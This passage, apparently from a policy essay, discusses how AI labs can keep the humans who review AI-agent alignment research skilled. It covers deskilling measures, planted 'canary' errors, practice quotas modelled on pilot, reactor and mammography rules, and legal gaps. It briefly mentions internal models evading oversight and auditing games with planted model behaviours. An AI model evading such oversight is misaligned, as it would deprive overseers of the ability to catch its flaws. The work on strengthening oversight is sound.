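ETE = later score without AI after one kind of practice − later score without AI after another

TRC = current score with AI − current score without AI

To measure the ETE, a lab would randomly assign reviewers to two ways of working for several months. One group might read an AI reviewer's report first, and the other might review without AI. After a delay, both groups would take the same kind of test on new studies, without AI. Trattner suggests waiting one or two weeks, and testing again later if people use the tool in their profession. To measure the TRC, the lab would randomly choose which test studies come with AI help.

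Trattner gives an invented example in which people score 70% on the later test if they practised with AI, 70% if they practised without it and 60% if they had no extra practice. Having the tool adds 20 points. The ETE of practising with AI is therefore zero compared with practising without it, and +10 points compared with no extra practice. Trattner calls the first result "verification on loan" because the extra 20 points disappear when the tool is removed, although people did learn something from the practice.

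Neither measure shows deskilling by itself. A negative ETE means one group did worse than the other, but both might have improved since the start. To show an actual loss, the lab also needs the baseline and tests of equal difficulty.

The design can easily go wrong, as one study shows. It randomly assigned 552 American adults to different ways of checking health claims, two of which used AI. One AI group judged 89% of claims correctly with AI and 69% without it, and the other scored 92% and 64%. But both groups had AI for only the first four of eight claims, so tiredness or practice could have affected the gap. About eight days later, 474 people returned for a test without AI, and the difference between the two AI groups was too uncertain to interpret. Trattner points out that a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that two groups are equally good. The lab has to decide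 in advance the largest difference it would ignore, then collect enough data to rule out a larger one.

A single lab may not have enough reviewers for this. If it split a team of ten into two groups of five, and each person read eight flawed studies, it would have only 40 results per group. That is enough to detect a difference between 80% and 50%, but not a much smaller one. Several labs could run the same trial and pool their results.

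### Checking reviewers during ordinary work

Reviewers probably try harder on a test day because they know that someone is watching. To see how carefully they usually work, a lab has to plant errors in live projects. Airports test baggage screeners this way. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, then notifies the screener that the threat was fictional. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the same approach for people who oversee AI agents, and call the planted errors canaries.

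Comparing the two kinds of test can help a lab choose a remedy. If reviewers find 80% of planted errors on test days but only 60% in live work, they still have the skill but aren't fully using it, which was one possible explanation for the Polish doctors' lower detection rate. Reviewers could also miss more errors in live work because errors are rarer there. In laboratory studies, people searching images miss more targets when targets are rare, largely because they become more willing to answer that no target is present. A test in which half the studies are flawed will therefore tend to overestimate the share of flaws that reviewers catch in ordinary work.

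Bainbridge's worry that operators would stop trusting a computer that failed on purpose applies less here, because reviewers are supposed to doubt what they read and the lab can tell them afterwards which errors it planted. Reviewers should also know in advance that the lab sometimes plants errors. Each planted error still takes up hours that a reviewer could have spent on genuine work, and the lab has to remove it before anyone uses the project in a safety assessment or as training data.

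Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing a canary (a planted error) could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A break does little harm, but retraining someone after a single miss would be an overreaction, because a reviewer who finds 80% of flaws will miss at least one of three planted errors about half the time.

They also list signs of weak review that need no planted errors. Each has an innocent explanation too.

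| Sign | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews get shorter while approvals stay the same | The reviewer is skimming | The reviewer now knows the method well |
| Complex projects take no longer than simple ones | The reviewer isn't following the details | The extra complexity is in routine code |
| The reviewer disagrees with the agent less often | The reviewer is giving in | The agent has improved |
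| The reviewer no longer asks for more evidence when the stakes are high | The reviewer has stopped looking | The reports now include that evidence |

Nobody appears to have tested whether these signs predict missed flaws in research. Review time is especially noisy. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that trained reviewers in the *BMJ* trial spent an average of 117 minutes on a paper and untrained reviewers 109, with a standard deviation of about 70 minutes in both groups. A lab should therefore compare a reviewer's time with their own past times on similar projects, not with other reviewers' times. If someone suddenly starts spending much less time on reviews, it makes sense to check whether they can still find a few planted errors.

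These records are also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and an employer could later use them to judge performance. Reviewers who know that the lab times them may leave a report open while they do something else. If the lab counts objections, they may object to trivial things. A lab can limit these problems by showing individual results only to the reviewer and reporting team averages to managers. That would make it harder to remove a reviewer who can't do the job. The lab would need a separate, longer test for that decision, with rules that everyone knows beforehand.

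### What planted errors can't test

People can plant only errors they have thought of, so reviewers could do well on planted errors and still miss a kind of mistake that only agents make. Anthropic similarly warns that the behaviours planted in its auditing games may not resemble those of real models. The best available remedy is to also test reviewers on flaws that nobody planted. When a later experiment overturns a result that reviewers had approved, the lab can give the original report to people who haven't seen it. Such cases are rare and include only flaws that somebody eventually found.

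Reviewers also learn which errors testers tend to plant. After a few rounds they may check first for leaked test questions and unfair comparisons, and their scores will rise even if they are no better at judging new work. The lab can change the kinds of error each time and ask outsiders to create some of them. Agents could write test studies much faster than people, but they may leave out the kinds of mistakes they don't notice in their own work.

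The hardest limit on these tests is that nobody knows whether some claims in alignment are true. If experts disagree about whether a set of experiments shows that a model is safe, a tester can't mark either verdict wrong. A tester can still plant a flaw that a reviewer should object to whether or not the model is safe, such as treating studies that share a doubtful assumption as independent. A lab can therefore test whether its reviewers notice bad reasoning about open questions, but not whether they would reach the right conclusion from good reasoning and incomplete evidence, although the decision to release a model may depend on that.

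## Rules and incentives that protect practice time

A lab may know how to train and test its reviewers and still not do it. Practice takes hours this week, while the benefit may be catching a flaw next year or preventing an accident.

### Why labs will probably practise too little

Researchers usually get less done in an afternoon when they work without AI. Their managers can count finished projects but can't see the flaws that out-of-practice reviewers miss. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that employers reward careful oversight and drop productivity targets that discourage it. They also want approvals to come from people who don't benefit from them. That is hard at an AI company, where reviewers may own shares that gain value if the next model comes out on time.

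Competition also discourages companies from setting aside time for practice, because a rival that doesn't may release its model first. If both companies set aside the time, neither falls behind. Each might therefore welcome a rule that binds them both, but be unwilling to start alone.

Skilled reviewers also protect people who don't pay for them. The practice schedule for ten reviewers would cost about $400,000 a year. Suppose it lowers the yearly chance of a serious accident by one in a thousand, and that such an accident would cost the company $100 million and everyone else $10 billion. Practice would be worth $100,000 a year to the company and $10.1 million to the world. A company that counted only its own losses would cancel it. The accident figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever most of the harm would fall on outsiders.

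### How much time practice costs

The delay depends on how much research slows down when people have fewer hours for it. Economists describe this with an elasticity, written ε: if human hours fall by 1%, output falls by about ε%. A programme that would take D months without practice then takes

D × (1 − p)^(−ε)

months if people spend a share p of their time on practice. The table shows the delay to a 12-month programme, both for 10% of people's time and for the 13% in the schedule for ten reviewers.

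| Elasticity | Delay with 10% practice | Delay with 13% practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (progress proportional to human hours) | 41 days | 55 days |
| 0.5 | 20 days | 26 days |
| 0.3 | 12 days | 16 days |
| 0.1 | 4 days | 5 days |

If the elasticity is 1 and 10% of time goes to practice, the programme takes about 13.3 months. With an elasticity of 0.3, output falls by about 3% and the delay is under two weeks.

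Nobody appears to have measured this elasticity for alignment research. It is probably low where agents run experiments day and night and people only set the direction. It could be close to 1 where finished work has to wait for a person's approval, as code already does at Anthropic. A lab could estimate it roughly by checking how its output changed in weeks when many researchers were on holiday.

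Practice delays the programme less if only an expert cadre does it. If reviewers make up a tenth of the research staff and spend 13% of their time on practice, total human hours fall by 1.3%. Even with an elasticity of 1, that delays the programme by about five days, unless everyone else is waiting for the reviewers.

Practice may help reviewers catch enough extra flaws to make up for the reading time it takes. A reviewer who practises for a tenth of their time reads a tenth fewer reports. If practice keeps them finding 80% of flaws, they catch as many as someone who reads full-time and finds 72%. In the earlier example of fading skill, with T at 24 months, a reviewer who stopped practising would fall from 80% to 72% in about two and a half months. If research skills fade much more slowly than that, practice takes longer to make up for the lost reading time.

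### Practice rules for pilots, reactor operators and doctors

Some professions don't leave practice to the employer's goodwill. They have recency requirements, which are rules that a person must have done a task a set number of times within a set period to remain qualified. American regulations contain one for airline pilots in eCFR's *Pilot qualification*, one for nuclear reactor operators in eCFR's *Conditions of licenses* and one for doctors who read mammograms in eCFR's *Quality standards*. (The eCFR is the government's online edition of its regulations.)

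| Who | Minimum | What they must do after a lapse | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots | Three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within 90 days; an approved simulator counts | Three takeoffs and landings under supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure | A check pilot certifies that they are proficient |
| Reactor operators | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter | At least 40 hours of shift work under a licensed operator, including a complete tour of the plant | The plant certifies that they are qualified |
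| Mammogram readers | 960 examinations in 24 months | 240 examinations under supervision, or fewer if that brings the total to 960 | Inspectors can examine the clinic's records |

Someone who falls below the minimum can keep their job, but they lose the right to do the work on their own until they regain it by working under supervision. An AI lab could copy this quite easily. A reviewer who missed a quarter's practice could still do research and write verdicts, but a colleague with up-to-date practice would have to make the final decision until the reviewer caught up.

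The rule for airline pilots has no provision on flying by hand. eCFR's *Pilot qualifications*, a separate rule for pilots on smaller commercial flights, is stricter on this point because it counts only takeoffs and landings in which the pilot alone handled the controls.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) covers everyday hand-flying in non-binding guidance, beginning with *Manual Flight Operations* (2013). In the more detailed *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), the FAA asks airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions permit, at least periodically for the whole departure and arrival. The captain decides when to do this, considering weather, traffic and fatigue. The FAA also advises airlines against setting quotas for hand-flying, such as ten hours a month, unless they have scientific evidence for the number. It does make some training compulsory, and had recently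 added several exercises to that programme, including hand-flying without reliable airspeed readings, the problem that the crew of Air France 447 faced.

There is little evidence that either the rule or the guidance keeps pilots skilled. The long-haul pilots whom Haslbeck and Hoermann tested landed roughly three times as often as the American minimum of three landings a quarter, and still flew less accurately than their short-haul colleagues. The minimum may be better than nothing, but it doesn't guarantee precise flying. A filing on omb.report describes a plan to ask 324 operators how they had responded to the guidance. No results appear to have been published, so it is unclear how many airlines changed anything.

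The shift requirement for reactor operators takes more time. Seven 8-hour shifts come to 56 hours, or about 11% of a full-time quarter, which is close to the share of time in the cost calculation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts a shift only if the operator holds a position that requires a licence and is responsible for its duties, so sitting in the control room isn't enough. By the same principle, a reviewer who adds a second signature to a colleague's verdict shouldn't get credit for a review.

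But an operator could work seven shifts without dealing with a fault, which is the situation Bainbridge worried about. The regulations therefore also require regular retraining. Nobody appears to have tested whether operators who work seven shifts a quarter handle emergencies better than those who work four.

The newer rule for advanced reactors, eCFR's *Training, examination, and proficiency program*, requires each plant to propose a programme that gives operators as much active work as they need to stay proficient, rather than setting a number of shifts. The regulator must approve the programme. Operators also take an examination at least every 24 months, and anyone who fails must stop operating the reactor until they have retrained and passed. NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) reports that the commission planned to revise its older licensing rules, but doesn't mention whether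 the shift minimum would change.

This approach suits alignment research better than a fixed quota, because labs don't yet know how often their reviewers need to practise. However, it relies on a regulator that can tell a good programme from a bad one.

### What the mammogram minimum achieves

The requirement for mammogram readers has the most evidence behind it, but the evidence is mixed. When regulators proposed experience requirements, they noted in the Federal Register (1996) that no continuing test of competence existed. They could, however, count examinations. Enforcement is fairly strict. According to a notice on GovInfo, federal or state inspectors visit clinics every year, and federal inspectors check a sample of the clinics that states have inspected.

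Some other countries set much higher minimums for how many mammograms a doctor must read. *A machine learning model based on readers' characteristics to predict their performances* gives minimums of 2,000 a year for Australia and 5,000 for European countries, compared with an average of 480 in the United States. It also lists studies of whether doctors who read more mammograms find more cancers. Some found that they do, others found no relationship, and one found a curved relationship.

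Reading too many mammograms may also do harm. *A survey by the European Society of Breast Imaging on radiologists’ preferences* cites a Norwegian study in which doctors did best if they read between 4,000 and 10,000 a year. Above that, they missed more cancers, possibly because they were tired or rushed. A lab that set a high minimum number of reviews could get the same result.

One study suggests that reading mammograms regularly helps radiologists clear healthy women more than it helps them find cancers. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms. The seven who didn't routinely read mammograms found 84% of the cancers, and the 21 who did found 85%. But the seven correctly cleared only 56% of the healthy women, compared with 66% for the routine readers. Their d′, a measure of how well they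 told the two groups of women apart, was about 1.1, compared with 1.4 for the routine readers. A test that counted only the cancers found would have shown almost no difference. Routine readers who read more than 5,000 mammograms a year did no better than those who read fewer. The study can't show that practice caused the gap, since the two groups of radiologists may have differed in other ways.

A minimum number of readings also can't show whether a particular doctor is any good. Burnside, Lin and colleagues (2014), in *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance*, calculated how many mammograms a doctor has to read before anyone can be confident that their detection rate is adequate. A doctor at the American median, who finds 4.4 cancers per thousand examinations, would have to read about 2,770 a year to rule out a rate below 2.4, which only the lowest tenth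 of doctors fall short of. A median doctor who reads the American minimum of 480 finds about two cancers a year, so one more or one fewer changes their rate by half.

Burnside and colleagues also followed four doctors for three years. Two had a year in which they fell below the 2.4 threshold, although all four were clearly adequate over the whole period. American law requires clinics to track their results but doesn't set a standard for individual doctors. Burnside and colleagues suggest giving doctors whose results look poor a further test that contains more cancers than usual, much as a lab's test days contain more flawed studies than ordinary work.

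### What AI laws and company policies ask of reviewers

The European Union's AI Act contains a duty of competence, but it was written for other kinds of work. As Mitchell and colleagues note, the Act calls for people who oversee high-risk AI systems to be able to spot anomalies, stay alert to automation bias and override the system. They complain that such frameworks contain little about whether overseers can realistically do all this each time they make a decision.

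Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and policing. An agent that runs alignment experiments in its developer's own lab doesn't normally count as high-risk, so Article 26 won't usually cover the people who check its research. Even where it applies, the Act doesn't specify how often overseers must practise or what test they must pass.

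The Act's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models is more relevant, because companies that sign it are expected to use qualified teams to evaluate their models. Degrees, publications and years of experience are better evidence that someone once had a skill than that they still have it, as the 747 pilots showed.

American state law has begun to cover AI developers' internal use of their models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. They must also describe how they use outside assessors. But a developer can meet these requirements without showing that any of its reviewers can find a flaw.

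The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind leave the same gap. They mainly describe which abilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards it would then need. None appears to set a minimum amount of practice for people who review alignment research, or to require a test of whether they can still review it. A framework could therefore require an expert to approve a safety assessment after the expert had lost the skill to judge it.

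The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let in could test this. Under the examination rules for advanced reactors, the plant writes the examination, lets the regulator review it and send a representative to attend, and promptly reports each person's results. An AI lab could likewise prepare the test studies and have the evaluators check them, watch the test and see the scores. The evaluators could also add some flaws of their own to the studies, which would make it harder for the lab to train its staff for the test.

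Permission to examine a lab's models doesn't automatically include permission to test its employees, so the agreement would have to mention testing explicitly. Employees might reasonably object if they could lose the right to approve work because of their first test. A lab could start by giving evaluators the team's average score, and add individual results once the tests were long enough to be fair. The evaluators should take the tests too, since they may also rely on AI for much of their research.

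### Ways to protect practice

A lab can start with measures it can adopt alone, but competition will weaken these first. Measures that involve outsiders take longer to set up but are harder to drop.

| Measure | Who can introduce it | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected time | One lab | It can start next week | Managers can cancel it before a deadline |
| Promotion criteria | One lab | Researchers have a personal reason to practise | Good reviewing is hard to measure |
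| Licences for reviewers | A government or professional body | The standard follows reviewers to their next employer | Few people could set the examination, and it would soon be out of date |
| Audit conditions | A government, or a contract with an outside evaluator | Outsiders can see whether practice and tests took place | Auditors may check only the paperwork |
| Joint commitments | Several labs | Rivals lose time together | Other companies can ignore them |

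The obvious first step is to protect time for practice. That protection will last longer if missing practice has consequences, so a lab should let people approve safety-critical work only if their practice is up to date. A manager who cancels a practice day would then have one fewer reviewer when a release needs approval.

Promotion criteria can support practice time if they reward work that a colleague can verify. A lab could give credit for finding a flaw that a later experiment confirmed, or for preparing a review drill well. If it rewarded the number of objections or hours, people would inflate those numbers. The criteria also shouldn't penalise researchers for completing fewer projects in a quarter when they spent two weeks working without AI.

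Licences seem premature because the field is so small that most examiners would have to come from the companies whose staff they were examining. But a lab could now borrow one idea from the mammography rules, which require doctors to have eight hours of training before they independently read images from a new type of equipment. The lab could require alignment reviewers to do some hands-on work with a new research method before they approve results that depend on it. This would help reviewers whose knowledge is out of date.

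An audit condition is more practical than a licence because it applies to only a few companies. It should require test results showing that reviewers can find flaws, as well as a record of their practice. Otherwise, a company could pass by showing that people with impressive qualifications signed every report.

### Can quotas avoid becoming a formality?

Hour quotas can easily become a formality. *Flying* magazine's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* calls renewing a lapsed landing qualification in a simulator "a routine chore" for relief pilots on international flights. A researcher could treat unassisted practice the same way by choosing an easy task each month and logging the hours.

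It makes sense to combine a modest practice quota for each person with tests that check whether the team as a whole is keeping its skill. Tests measure skill more directly than a quota does, but short tests are too unreliable to decide which individuals can skip practice. A reviewer who finds 70% of flaws would still find at least seven out of eight on a test about a quarter of the time. Meeting a quota reliably shows that someone practised, but not that they learned anything.

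The minimum should also be provisional, because the aviation regulator's warning about setting quotas without evidence applies here. A lab should write down in advance which test results would lead it to change the quarterly schedule. If it waits until it is under pressure to release a model, it will probably find reasons to cut practice.

### Delay and the companies that don't sign

Carlsmith wants to automate alignment research because delaying it is dangerous if other AI work continues. If alignment researchers lose 12 days a year to practice and the people making models more powerful lose none, safety research falls further behind. A lab that is days away from fixing a known danger in a model already in use should finish the fix before holding practice days.

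That is a reason to postpone practice in an emergency, but a weak reason to abandon it, because at other times a lab can deal with the lost review time in other ways. If practice takes 10% of reviewers' hours, the lab needs about 11% more reviewers to make up for it, or roughly one extra person for a team of ten. At $150 an hour, that person costs about $312,000 a year. Suitable people are scarce, so the lab may have to wait for one or take a researcher off other work. It could also hold back the next model until the reviewers have finished, which would spread the delay across the whole company. Companies that can't accept even that delay are probably the least likely to act on a reviewer's objection.

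A joint commitment to practice time would reduce the competitive disadvantage for each lab. Labs could agree on a minimum amount of practice, build a common set of test studies from published research and compare their results every six months. Sharing results would also help them detect smaller losses of skill. Test scores reveal little about a lab's next model, so they should be easier to share than most internal information. The labs would still need to check that competition law allows the agreement.

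Such a commitment binds only the companies that sign it. If the elasticity is 0.3, a company that refuses gains about 12 days a year on its rivals, who could probably tolerate that. If it is close to 1, the company gains about six weeks, and some signatories may want to leave. The company that refuses may also be the one whose reviewers most need practice, and its mistakes would still mostly harm other people. Only a legal requirement could bind that company, and only in countries willing to enforce it. Governments could write such a requirement more easily if a few labs had already tried one and published how much it slowed them down.
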